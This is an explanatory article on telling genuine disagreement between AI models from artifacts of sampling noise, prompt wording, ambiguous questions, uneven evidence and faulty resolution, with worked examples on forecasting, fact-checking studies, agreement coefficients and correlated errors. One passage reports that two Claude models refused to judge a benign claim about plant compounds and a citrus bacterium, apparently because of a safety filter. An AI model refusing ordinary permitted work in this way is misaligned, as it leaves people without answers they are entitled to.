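# Telling Real Disagreement Between AI Systems from Artifacts of Prompting and Question Resolution

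## What counts as a real disagreement between AI systems?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often give different answers to the same question. Sometimes this is because the models hold different views. But their answers can also differ by chance, because of the wording of the request, or because the question was unclear, and in those cases the difference is poor evidence of either model's views.

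The problem is easy to see in forecasting because the answers are numbers. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to write 1,499 forecasting questions. One was whether the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) count of measles cases in the United States in 2025 would reach 2,000 by December 31. Suppose one model answers 70% and another answers 40%. Any of the following could explain the gap.

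| Source of the gap | In the measles question | Change that should remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The model that answered 70% would have answered 45% on another try | Run both models again, several times |
| Prompt and format | One model had to give a percentage, the other a yes or no with a confidence rating | Reword the prompt and use one format for both |
| Different readings | One model counts the cases that the CDC has published by December 31, the other all cases that began by then, some of which the CDC will publish in January | Clarify the question |
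| Different evidence | One model found last week's case count, the other nothing later than the summer | Give both models the same documents |
| Faulty resolution | Somebody records "no" although the count reached 2,000, and the better forecast looks like the worse one | Correct the recorded answer or cancel the question |
| Different beliefs about the world | One model expects the outbreaks to spread, the other expects them to die out | None of the above |

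An *item* is any question, claim, text or request that an evaluator gives to the models. A *split item* is one where the recorded answers differ by more than a stated threshold, such as 20 percentage points. A *substantive disagreement* is a difference in the models' positions on the same proposition, or in their values, that persists across runs and wordings and when the models have equal evidence. To test for one, an evaluator makes each change in the table and checks how much of the gap between the answers remains.

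The causes of a gap between two systems are rarely easy to separate. A thirty-point gap may be five points of chance, fifteen of evidence and ten of belief, so researchers should measure how much the gap shrinks after each change, such as clarifying the question or giving both systems the same documents. Clarifying a question also rewords it, so they need to compare the result with a rewording that clarifies nothing. Researchers can't give two finished models the same training data, so differences in background remain even when both have the same documents. These differences arguably count as part of a real disagreement, because people's views also rest on their backgrounds.

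### From prompt to answer

*Elicitation* is everything an evaluator does to get an answer out of a model: the prompt (the text the model receives), the answer format, the settings, the tools and the rule for picking the final answer out of the reply. An *elicitation artifact* is a difference between recorded answers that comes from the elicitation rather than from the models' views.

A model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software samples one, meaning it draws at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at 0 the software always takes the most probable token. Even then, replies vary in practice. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering post from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this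 to rounding. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them slightly changes the sum, and that order depends on how many requests the server is handling at the time.

Evaluators cannot turn down the randomness on some current models. Anthropic's *migration guide* for Claude Opus 5 warns that any non-default temperature returns an error, and its *Release notes* for October 7, 2026 carry a similar warning about Claude Haiku 5.5. Evaluators can instead use *repeat runs*, which are fresh answers from the same model to the same prompt. The *noise floor* is how much a model differs from itself across repeat runs. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) tested forecasts of whether cancer trials would be completed and found a low noise floor, with a median standard deviation of about 2 percentage points for every model, so a gap of 30 points is unlikely to be luck.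 But one model, DeepSeek, jumped between 0 and 100 on 21% of the trials that the researchers reran, and a single run of such a model can produce almost any gap.

Many forecasting systems also search the web before they answer, a step known as web retrieval. Two runs of the same model can then give different forecasts because their searches returned different pages. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) includes forecasts with and without this source of variation. For 15 events on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, each run searched separately. For 59 games of an American college basketball tournament, the system wrote scouting reports on each team once and reused them for every forecast. Bosse and colleagues also separated research from judgment by having an agent gather the evidence and a model then turn it into a probability in a single call. This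 let them give Gemini 3 Pro the research that GPT-5 had collected. An *evidence-matched comparison* is a test in which all models reason from the same supplied documents.

Retrieval can also reveal the answer when evaluators test models on past events. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) limited a search for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo to January through September 2024 and still got a page that highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced that October. A model that finds such a page does not need to forecast. If another model misses the page and answers differently, the two differ only in their evidence.

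### Forecasts, scores and resolutions

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1, or 0% and 100%, for how likely an event is. Researchers often grade it with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. If the measles count reaches 2,000, the 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and the 40% forecast scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. If the count falls short, the scores are 0.49 and 0.16. A model's score on a set of questions is the average of its scores on the individual questions.

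A single outcome is weak evidence about which of two forecasts was better. If the right probability is 70%, a model that answers 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, against 0.30 for a model that answers 40% (lower is better), yet it will do worse on three questions in ten. An evaluator would need about 37 independent questions with this same gap before the expected lead was twice its standard error. For forecasts of 70% and 60%, the number is about 340. Bosse and colleagues generate questions in bulk partly because so many outcomes are needed. When models split on a single item, waiting for the outcome won't show what they disagreed about.

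Besides a title, a forecasting question also needs *resolution criteria*, the written rules for whether it resolves yes or no, and a *resolution source*, the publication or dataset used to decide the answer. Bosse and colleagues told their agents to define every relevant term, give a start date and an end date with a time zone, and make sure that a source would exist on the closing day. They gave the example of asking whether Putin and Zelensky would meet before 2026, a question that is useless until someone defines what counts as a meeting.

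After the closing day, a *resolver* (a person or an AI system) looks up what happened and records yes or no. If nobody can resolve the question fairly, the resolver cancels it, which is called an *annulment*. Bosse and colleagues used AI agents as resolvers and had an expert recheck 100 of the results. The expert found two wrong answers and two questions that the agents should have annulled.

A wrong recorded answer changes a forecast's score but not the forecast itself, which the model made months earlier. If the measles count reaches 2,000 and the resolver records "no", the 70% forecast's score goes from 0.09 to 0.49 and the 40% forecast's score goes from 0.36 to 0.16, which reverses the two models' ranking. Unclear criteria have an earlier effect, because they can lead models to interpret the question differently when they make their forecasts. *Resolution artifacts* are differences that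 come from unclear criteria, an unusable source or a wrong recorded answer.

### Three senses of "real"

Someone who calls a disagreement real may mean that it is repeatable, that it is about the same proposition, or that it is about the world. These meanings are easy to confuse, but a disagreement can fit one and not another. For example, two systems could repeatedly give different figures for a stock's trading volume because one means the number of shares that changed hands and the other means dollar volume, which *Can market volumes reveal traders' rationality and a new risk premium?* (2024) explains as the total value traded over a period.

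Suppose a stock trades 10 million shares at $20 on Monday and 8 million at $30 on Tuesday, and two models are asked whether volume rose. A model that always reads "volume" as the number of shares traded will answer no, while one that always reads it as dollar volume will answer yes, since that rose from $200 million to $240 million. An evaluator could rerun the question a hundred times and get the same split each time, even though the two models may agree about every price and every trade.

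Philosophers call this a verbal dispute. In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers uses the term for a dispute over a sentence that arises wholly from disagreement about what some expression in it means. In William James's classic example, a man circles a tree while a squirrel keeps to the far side of the trunk, and bystanders argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. To test for a verbal dispute, Chalmers proposes the method of elimination, which is to bar the contested word and see whether the parties still disagree about anything. If we bar "volume" and ask both models how many shares changed hands and at what price, they no longer disagree about the stock. If one model had put Tuesday's trading at 8 million shares and the other at 12 million, they would still disagree. Some disputes are partly verbal and partly substantive.

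Chalmers holds that whether a dispute is verbal depends on the parties as well as the sentence. An evaluator therefore cannot certify a question as clear for all models, because two models may read it the same way while a third reads it differently. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) makes a related argument that ambiguity should be treated as model-dependent, since two models given the same question may produce different subsets of its valid answers. Two models can also both answer "yes" and mean different things by it, so agreement deserves the same scrutiny as disagreement.

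Differences in how models read a question still matter. In a forecasting tournament, good criteria define "volume", and a model that reads the word differently will lose points however well it understands the market. That error is worth knowing about, but it is an error in reading the question rather than in understanding the market.

Models can give repeatably different answers to the same proposition only because they report their confidence differently. In the cancer-trial test, DeepSeek answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of trials. Platt scaling, a standard correction that maps a model's stated probabilities onto more realistic ones, improved its Brier score from 0.223 to 0.148. So DeepSeek probably differed from the other models partly because it overstated its confidence. A "100" from DeepSeek may reflect much the same view of a trial as an "85" from another model.

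Saying that a model "holds" a view is shorthand, since a model need not have one settled view. Reber and colleagues compared runs of a single model to look for *cruxes*, sub-questions on which two answers differ and whose answer could change the conclusion. Nine runs on a basketball game produced a median of 28 cruxes. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) tests whether one model's forecasts on related questions are consistent by calculating the profit a bettor could lock in against them. For GPT-OSS-120B and 14 questions about a stock on a given day, the profit was at least 0.1% of the stake in 48 of 100 cases. It is therefore safer to read "this model holds 70%" as describing the centre and spread of its answers over many runs and wordings. Two models disagree when the distributions of their answers are separated.

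### Who needs the distinction

Evaluators need to tell real disagreements from artifacts because only questions that some models get right and others get wrong affect a ranking. In a pilot for *LiveSearch* (2026), a benchmark of financial web search, 11 models split on 35 of 86 questions. The errors came mainly from mismatches between what web pages presented and what the questions specified, such as a different definition or trading day. A ranking based on such questions measures careful reading at least as much as knowledge of markets.

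How to combine two forecasts depends on why they differ. If one model forecasts 70% and another 40% because of chance, averaging is sensible, and more runs would be better still. If one model has a newer case count, averaging loses information, and the other model should be given the count and run again. If the models interpreted the question differently, the 55% average isn't a forecast of either event.

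Researchers who use models to label texts also have to work out what a disagreement means. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) argue that when a model's label differs from a human's, the model may be wrong, the human may be wrong, or the text and coding rules may allow several defensible interpretations. They had 13 models and three doctoral students label texts from 14 political science studies under identical instructions, and measured the students' consistency after correcting for chance agreement. The models disagreed most on the texts that also divided the students, and clearer instructions raised agreement. A researcher who treats every mismatch as a model error may therefore replace a model when the instructions need revising.

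Nakamura and colleagues recommend using disagreement among models to identify texts that need human review, which makes sense because the reviewer is looking for ambiguity. Disagreement is a less reliable guide to how far to trust a forecast. *When AI Advisors Agree* (2026) cites earlier work in which the spread among forecasters failed to capture the uncertainty from future shocks common to all of them, and advises testing spread against the ordinary risk of the task before using it to measure confidence. Two models with the same blind spot will both answer 70%, so the spread will not reveal their error. Models will also appear to disagree about measles if the question is ambiguous and they read "by December 31" differently.

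## How often do leading models disagree, and what do the figures count?

Published figures for how often leading AI models disagree range from 3% to 67%, and both extremes come from the same fact-checking company. The 3% figure is the share of claims that one model called true and another called false. The 67% figure is the share on which five models did not all choose the same label, including splits between "True" and "Mostly True". Any such figure depends on what counts as a disagreement and on how often the models would agree by chance.

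### The two Lenz studies

Lenz runs a platform where users submit claims for checking. In May 2026 its chief executive published a first study, *Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, 2026), in which he put 1,000 recent claims to five AI systems. Lenz had first rewritten each claim as a neutral statement. For example, one user's outburst about Canadian authorities "throwing Christians in jail" became the claim that, as of April 4, 2026, the authorities had jailed individuals for publicly quoting the Bible because of their beliefs. The prompt told the systems to answer with exactly one of four labels and no explanation, but did not define the labels.

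The August version of Lenz's *Beyond Benchmarks*, by Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova (2026), used 1,000 newer claims. All five systems gave a usable answer to 997 of them. In the table, a step is the distance between neighbouring labels, so True and False are three steps apart in the May version and four in the August version.

| | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | True, Mostly True, Misleading, False | True, Mostly True, Mixed, Mostly False, False |
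| Definitions in the prompt | None | One line for each label |
| Reply | Label only | Two to four sentences of reasoning, then a label and a confidence from 1 to 10 |
| Systems | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Sonar Pro, and Gemini 3 Pro both with and without search | Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro with search, GPT-5.6-Sol, Grok 4.5, Sonar Deep Research |
| Web search | Two of five systems | All five |
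| All five chose the same label | 33% of claims | 37% |
| At least two steps apart | 34% | 23% |
| True against False | 21% | 3% |
| Krippendorff's alpha (explained below) | 0.639 | 0.77 |

Between May and August, splits between True and False fell from 21% of claims to 3%. Lenz changed the claims, systems, labels, instructions and web access all at once, so there is no way to tell which change caused the fall. The added Mostly False label may explain some of it, because in May a system that found a claim mostly false had to choose between Misleading and False. But even if every Mostly False verdict in August had been False, at most 11% of the claims would have split between True and False. That is about half the May rate, so other changes probably mattered too. Lenz warns against comparing the numbers across versions.

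Lenz describes the August claims as entirely new, but at least one appears in both versions. The repeated claim is that a 2024 gender index offers a downloadable dataset with a field labelled "required annual change", and it is among the twenty claims with the widest splits both times. In May the two systems with web search answered False, while the other three answered True or Mostly True. In August all five could search, but their verdicts still ranged from False to True, perhaps because systems with access to the same web can find different evidence.

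Lenz runs a fact-checking service and stands to gain if people distrust single chatbots, but it published the verdicts claim by claim, so others can check the count. Neither study has an answer key, so the figures don't show which system was right.

### How the setup helped to produce splits

The systems used the middle labels at very different rates. In August, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered True or False on 83% of claims and Sonar Deep Research on only 43%. Given how often each system used each label, the two could have matched on at most about 60% of claims, so about 40 of their 51 points of disagreement were unavoidable. They matched on 49%. The different rates could reflect real disagreement, if Gemini found more of the claims wholly accurate. Gemini could also be using True for claims with larger caveats than Sonar allows under that label. The prompt defined Mostly True as "largely accurate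 with minor caveats or omissions", which doesn't settle how minor a caveat must be to leave a claim True.

Neither study let a system answer "I don't know". In early tests, some models often declined to judge hard claims while others always gave a verdict, and Jordanov removed the option so that the comparison would be symmetric. A model without the facts therefore has to guess. Three of the twenty widest splits in May were about recent news: whether Donald Trump had said that Gulf allies asked for a delay to an attack on Iran, whether Volodymyr Zelensky had been nominated for the 2026 Nobel Peace Prize, and whether a startup had raised $1 million. On all three, both systems with search answered True, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro without search answered False. Gemini 3 Pro chose different labels with and without search on 25% of all claims.

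The August systems could at least report low confidence. Gemini gave the lowest rating, 1 out of 10, to 24 of its verdicts, all of them True or False rather than anything in between. Either these were guesses that the study counted as verdicts, or Gemini used 1 to mean full certainty, in which case the confidence ratings mean different things for different systems. Lenz found that the systems agreed much less on confidence (alpha 0.44) than on verdicts.

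One of the five columns in the August data mixes two models. Claude Fable 5 gave no valid answer to 145 claims, even after a retry, so Lenz sent them to Claude Opus 4.8 and recorded its answers under Fable 5's name. Three claims still had no verdict. About one in seven of the verdicts listed for Fable 5 came from Opus 4.8. These claims are probably not a random sample, because a safety filter can cause such failures. For example, both models refused to judge a claim about plant compounds and a citrus bacterium. The reported 67% match between Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol is actually between GPT-5.6-Sol and a mix of the two Claude models.

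Lenz also ran each claim only once per system, so there is no measure of how much a system's answers vary between runs. Some of the one-step splits, and perhaps some of the wider ones, may be due to chance.

### Benchmarks and the limit that accuracy sets

Multiple-choice exams avoid some of these problems because each question has an answer key and the options don't overlap. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, compared models' answers on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 questions from 14 subjects. Pairs of models that each got more than 60% right gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of the questions. On GPQA, a set of 448 expert-level science questions, the range was 17% to 32%. The models' MMLU-Pro answers came from the benchmark's creators, who published it in 2024, and newer models have replaced the ones they tested.

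Yang and Wang argue that the variation "is not random noise" because the evaluations used fixed prompts and deterministic decoding (a temperature of 0). They conclude that it points to systematic differences in how the models represent and reason about information. Deterministic decoding does remove most of the randomness between runs, but a repeatable disagreement can still be trivial. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, give the example of one model that assigns probabilities of 49% and 51% to two options and another that assigns 51% and 49%. Under deterministic decoding, these nearly identical models would give opposite answers every time, and a slight rewording might flip either answer. Using one fixed prompt can't show whether a disagreement would survive rewording, so evaluators have to try several.

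A faulty answer-extraction script also repeats its errors exactly when it is rerun. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, first graded replies with a script that took the first letter it found as the answer, which systematically mis-scored wordy models. A better script changed one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points and the average model's by 5.

Disagreements between models can have serious consequences, whatever their cause. Yang and Wang had eight models rescore pupils' essays from a trial of a literacy programme. The estimated effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 depending on the model, compared with 0.44 using the original human scores. They also had eight models relabel news reports from Russian state television. Human coders had found that the reports were more likely to link officials to good economic news than to bad, but labels from two of the models reversed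 that result.

Accuracy limits how often two models can disagree on questions with one right answer. When both are right they give the same answer, so they can only split where at least one is wrong. Suppose the first model is right on a share *a*₁ of the questions and the second on a share *a*₂, and that their errors are independent. Then exactly one of them is right on this share of the questions:

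*a*₁(1 − *a*₂) + *a*₂(1 − *a*₁)

If two models are each right on 85% of questions and their errors are independent, exactly one of them will be right on 0.85 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.15 = 25.5% of questions. Both will be wrong on another 2.25%, where they might choose the same wrong answer or different ones. If their errors never overlapped, they would disagree on only 30%, the maximum at that accuracy. At 95% accuracy, exactly one would be right on 9.5% of questions if errors are independent, and the maximum disagreement is 10%.

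This makes the MMLU-Pro figures look less dramatic. Yang and Wang describe models that each "get 7 out of 10 questions right". Two such models with independent errors would differ in correctness on 42% of questions, more than the highest disagreement rate between any two top models. Models at that level therefore made the same mistakes more often than they would by chance. Disagreement on such benchmarks will also fall as models improve, whether or not they reason more alike.

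### Correcting agreement for luck

Two raters who both say "True" to nearly everything will agree most of the time, even if neither looks at the claims. Artstein gives the example of a project that labelled passages about renaming genes. These passages made up about 200 of the text's 19,000 words and symbols. Two annotators who marked completely different sets of 200 would still agree that 98% of the text was not about renaming genes.

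*Chance-corrected agreement* is agreement beyond what the raters' overall answer frequencies would produce by luck. For two raters, the usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the observed share of items on which the raters agree and *P*ₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two models each call 90 of 100 claims True, with these results:

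| | Model B: True | Model B: False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A: True** | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| **Model A: False** | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two models agree on 84 of the 100 claims, so *P*ₒ is 0.84. By chance, both would answer True on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of claims and False on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so *P*ₑ is 0.82. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11. It is low because the models agreed on only 2 of the 18 claims that at least one of them called False. If each had answered True half the time, the same 84% agreement would give a kappa of 0.68.

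Kappa is also imprecise when one answer dominates. With 100 claims, the margin of error on the 0.11 figure is roughly plus or minus 0.4, so the two models' true agreement could be no better than chance or could be moderate.

For larger panels, Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, describe Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha as the most flexible measures for unordered labels. Fleiss' kappa uses the same formula with different inputs. If *n* raters label item *i*, and *n*ᵢⱼ of them choose label *j*, the share of rater pairs that agree on the item is

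*P*ᵢ = Σⱼ *n*ᵢⱼ(*n*ᵢⱼ − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

With five raters, a 4–1 split gives a *P*ᵢ of 0.6 and a 3–2 split gives 0.4. *P*ₒ is the average of *P*ᵢ over all items. *P*ₑ is Σⱼ *p*ⱼ², where *p*ⱼ is the share of all answers that used label *j*.

Fleiss' kappa treats True against Mostly True as no better than True against False. Krippendorff's alpha can give partial credit for near misses:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

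*D*ₒ is the average disagreement between answers to the same item, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between answers drawn at random from the whole dataset. The researcher chooses how to measure the disagreement between two labels. For ordered labels, the standard measure counts the answers that fall between the two, adds half of the answers that use either label, and squares the result, so the weight of a disagreement depends on how often raters use each label. In Lenz's August data, a True–False split weighs about four times as much as a True–Mostly True split, compared with 16 times on an evenly spaced scale.

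How much agreement rose between the two Lenz studies depends on the coefficient used. Alpha rose from 0.639 in May to 0.77 in August. But pairs of systems chose the same label on an average of 60% of claims in May and 63% in August. Given the label frequencies Lenz reports, those rates correspond to a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.41 in May and 0.47 in August. The August systems were only slightly more likely to choose the same label, and most of the gain in alpha came from smaller disagreements.

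Krippendorff, whom Lenz cites, recommends relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80. These cut-offs are less reliable than they look, because alpha can fall even as disagreement becomes rarer. All five systems gave a confidence of 9 or 10 on 451 of the August claims. Only 3% of those claims had verdicts two or more steps apart, compared with 23% overall, yet their alpha was 0.73, slightly lower than for the full set. The verdicts on those claims varied less, so randomly paired answers would also have disagreed less. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, argue that weighted coefficients like alpha may suit many labelling tasks better than kappa, but concede that their values are even harder to interpret.

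### Do the models make the same mistakes?

With an answer key, researchers can check whether two models fail on the same questions. Goel and colleagues start from error consistency, which uses the kappa formula but defines *P*ₒ as the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and *P*ₑ as *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂). For two models that are each 85% right, *P*ₑ is 0.745. If they are both right or both wrong on 84% of questions, their error consistency is (0.84 − 0.745) / 0.255 = 0.37.

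Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues propose a replacement, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), which compares the answers themselves and uses the probability each model gives to every option. Its observed agreement is the chance that an answer drawn from one model would match an answer drawn from the other. CAPA doesn't measure whether two models are equally unsure. Two identical models that put 50% on each option of every two-option question would score 0, because their randomly drawn answers would match half the time, which is the rate expected by chance.

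Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend for 349 models. In one of its datasets, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any link between them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, which the paper attributes to shared misconceptions. A wrong answer key would produce the same pattern, so an evaluator who sees many strong models choose the same "wrong" option should check the key.

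A panel can disagree a lot and still share many of its errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Alpha was only 0.55, yet all nine models were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would predict fewer than one. Kohli converts the average correlation between two models' errors, φ, into a number of effectively independent votes among *k* judges:

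*n*_eff = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)φ]

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391 between their errors, the panel is equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. But the label counted as correct was the one most of 100 people chose, so some of these shared errors may be readings that a minority of people would defend.

Chen proves that pairwise correlations don't determine how often three or more models all fail together. Suppose three models each get half of the questions wrong, and each pair fails together on a quarter of them, the rate expected by chance. All three might answer a quarter of the questions correctly, with exactly two failing on each of the rest, so that all three never fail together. Or all three could fail on a quarter of the questions, with exactly one failing on each of the rest. The pairwise correlations are zero in both cases. In Chen's data, all 67 models missed 17 of 330 mathematics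 problems, more than twice the number predicted from the pairwise correlations.

Forecasters' errors can be correlated even when their forecasts are not. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. It concludes that the three models are in effect "a single oracle with noise". But if an error is the forecast minus the outcome, every forecaster's error on a question includes the same outcome, which raises the correlation. Suppose half of the questions resolve yes, and two forecasters pick their forecasts independently at random, with an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.8. To show that the models think alike, a researcher would need to compare their error correlation with a baseline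 of this kind.

Without an answer key, two models that agree on a wrong answer look the same as two that agree on a right one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, partly solve this by giving each model a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error, whichever statement is true. The test misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one. In tests of 15 open-weight models, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the method could confirm at least 11% without an answer key.

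### Why no coefficient identifies the cause

Kappa, alpha and the measures of error overlap are all calculated from the recorded answers, and different causes can produce the same answers. In the example above, kappa would be 0.11 whether the 16 split claims came from chance, an ambiguous word or different views. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* similarly notes that alpha does not separate systematic bias from random variation.

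To find the cause of a disagreement, researchers need to make a deliberate change and collect new answers. By repeating runs and rewording prompts, they can estimate *variance components*, the parts of the total variation that come from each source, such as the model or the prompt. If 10 of the 16 disagreements disappear when the models receive the same evidence, and 2 disappear when the models just answer again, then different evidence probably accounts for about 8.

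## Why does searching for questions that split models turn up flawed questions?

Capable models give the same answer to most questions, so evaluators who want to study disagreements usually have to search for questions that split two models or that one model gets wrong. Both searches also pick up flawed questions, because an ambiguous word can split two models that agree about the facts, and a wrong answer key makes a correct model look mistaken.

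Suppose an evaluator asks two models 1,000 questions, 4% of which are flawed. The models split on 60% of the flawed questions and 5% of the sound ones.

| | Questions | Share that split the models | Split items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 40 | 60% | 24 |
| Sound | 960 | 5% | 48 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 7.2% | 72 |

A third of the split items are flawed, compared with one in 25 of the original questions. In general, if *f* is the share of questions that are flawed, and flawed and sound questions split the models at rates *s*₁ and *s*₂, then

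flawed share of split items = *f s*₁ / [*f s*₁ + (1 − *f*) *s*₂]

The problem gets worse as models improve. If both models learn more of the answers and split on only 2% of sound questions, those questions produce about 19 splits. The flawed ones still produce 24, more than half of the total. Cleaning up the questions before the search helps. If only 1% are flawed and the split rates are those in the table, flawed questions account for 11% of the splits.

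### How the searches work

The simplest method is for people to write questions until a model fails. The best-known example is ANLI, a dataset for natural language inference, the task that Kohli gave to nine models. The task is to decide whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it or is neutral. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes how ANLI's creators collected it. Crowd workers wrote examples, saw immediately whether a model had labelled them correctly, and had an incentive to write ones that it got wrong. In the first of three rounds, the workers wrote against an early language model called BERT-Large, and in the other two they wrote against RoBERTa-Large. The creators trained each new model on the examples from earlier rounds.

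Adversarial filtering starts from an existing dataset and removes the questions that are easy for a chosen model, known as the adversary. The AFLite algorithm does this in rounds:

1. The adversary converts each question into a list of numbers, which is its internal representation of the text.
2. Many simple classifiers learn to predict the answers from these numbers, each using a different random part of the data.
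3. The software calculates what share of the classifiers' predictions for each question are correct.
4. It removes questions whose share is above a threshold and starts again with the rest, until a round finds too few easy questions to continue.

*Maximum discrepancy competition* compares models two at a time, and it needs no answer key to choose the questions. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*, used it to rank eight chatbots on four skills. For each skill they generated 30,000 instructions and collected every chatbot's responses. For each pair of chatbots, they then picked the instruction *x* with the lowest value of

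*M*(*f*₁(*x*), *f*₂(*x*)) + *λM*(*x*, *I*)

Here *f*₁(*x*) and *f*₂(*x*) are the two responses, *M* measures how similar two texts are in meaning, and *I* is the set of instructions already chosen. The second term keeps the chosen instructions varied, and *λ* sets its weight. Without that term, four of the ten writing instructions chosen for one comparison were about poetry. Eight chatbots make 28 pairs, so ten instructions per pair came to 280 comparisons for each skill. Thirteen postgraduate volunteers judged the comparisons, choosing the better response or declaring a tie. The researchers used the results to rank the chatbots by Elo rating, the system used in chess.

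Chatbots can respond differently without disagreeing. Two chatbots asked for a short story will write different ones, and both may be good. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that such a pair contributes little to the ranking, so they allowed ties.

Cognitive scientists use a related method to compare neural networks as models of human vision. Several networks may classify ordinary pictures in the same way, so those pictures can't show which network best matches human vision. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) instead uses software to adjust an image until the networks disagree, for example until one confidently classifies it as a 3 and another as a 7. People then judge the same image, and the network that predicts their judgments more accurately is the better model. Ambiguity is a flaw in a factual test with a single correct answer, but it is less of a problem here, because a good model of human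 vision should also predict when people are unsure.

### What filtering does to a ranking

Phang and colleagues tested how much the choice of adversary matters. They used each of 18 language models separately to filter four datasets: MNLI and SNLI, which test natural language inference, and Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, which are multiple-choice tests of common sense. They tested separately trained versions of all 18 models on every filtered set and averaged the results over repeated training and filtering runs.

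Filtering with stronger adversaries generally left harder questions. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary, and guessing would get about 33%. The ranking of the models also changed with the adversary, particularly on MNLI and SNLI. Some of that change is chance, because a few questions can move a model several places when every score lies between 35% and 45%. On the two commonsense datasets, the stronger models still tended to score higher, although the exact order varied.

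Models did especially badly on questions filtered by an adversary built on the same pretrained model as they were. Nearly all of them ranked several places lower than on the full dataset, and none ranked higher. This makes the filtered set a poor basis for comparing the adversary with other models.

The filtering also favoured questions that people disagreed about. Five crowd workers had labelled each MNLI and SNLI example, and an example entered the dataset only if at least three of them agreed. Stronger adversaries left examples with lower agreement, while the examples that AFLite removed in its first round had consistently high agreement. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the surviving examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. But if the workers split 3–2 on an example, a model that gives the minority's answer is marked wrong even though two of the five workers chose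 the same answer.

ANLI showed a similar pattern. Most models did no better than guessing on the second and third rounds, but RoBERTa-Large, which the crowd workers had been trying to fool, did much worse than guessing. The evidence on datasets written to fool a particular model is weaker, because crowd workers had targeted only two of the 18 models.

The 18 models were tiny by current standards, with between 45 million and 1.5 billion parameters, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to today's chatbots. But their cause does not depend on model size. Keeping the questions that one model fails makes that model look worse than it is. Filtering with several different adversaries might spread the disadvantage more evenly, but Phang and colleagues expect that it would still oversample contested examples, since this happened across adversaries.

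### Giveaway cues

Some questions contain clues that let a model guess the answer without doing the task. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) traces such clues to how researchers framed the task for the crowd workers who wrote the examples, and calls the resulting patterns *annotation artifacts*. In one SNLI example, the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The contradictory hypothesis is that she is *not* taking money for any of her sticks. Adding "not" is an easy way to write a contradiction, so the word becomes a clue to the label. For neutral hypotheses, workers often added a purpose, such as the woman selling sticks to help provide for her family.

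To measure how well the label can be predicted from these clues, the researchers ran a hypothesis-only test, in which they trained a simple classifier to predict the label without seeing the premise. The classifier used only single words and pairs of neighbouring words from the hypothesis. It was right on about two-thirds of SNLI examples, where guessing would be right about a third of the time. Nobody can know whether a hypothesis follows from a premise they haven't seen, so the classifier must have used the clues.

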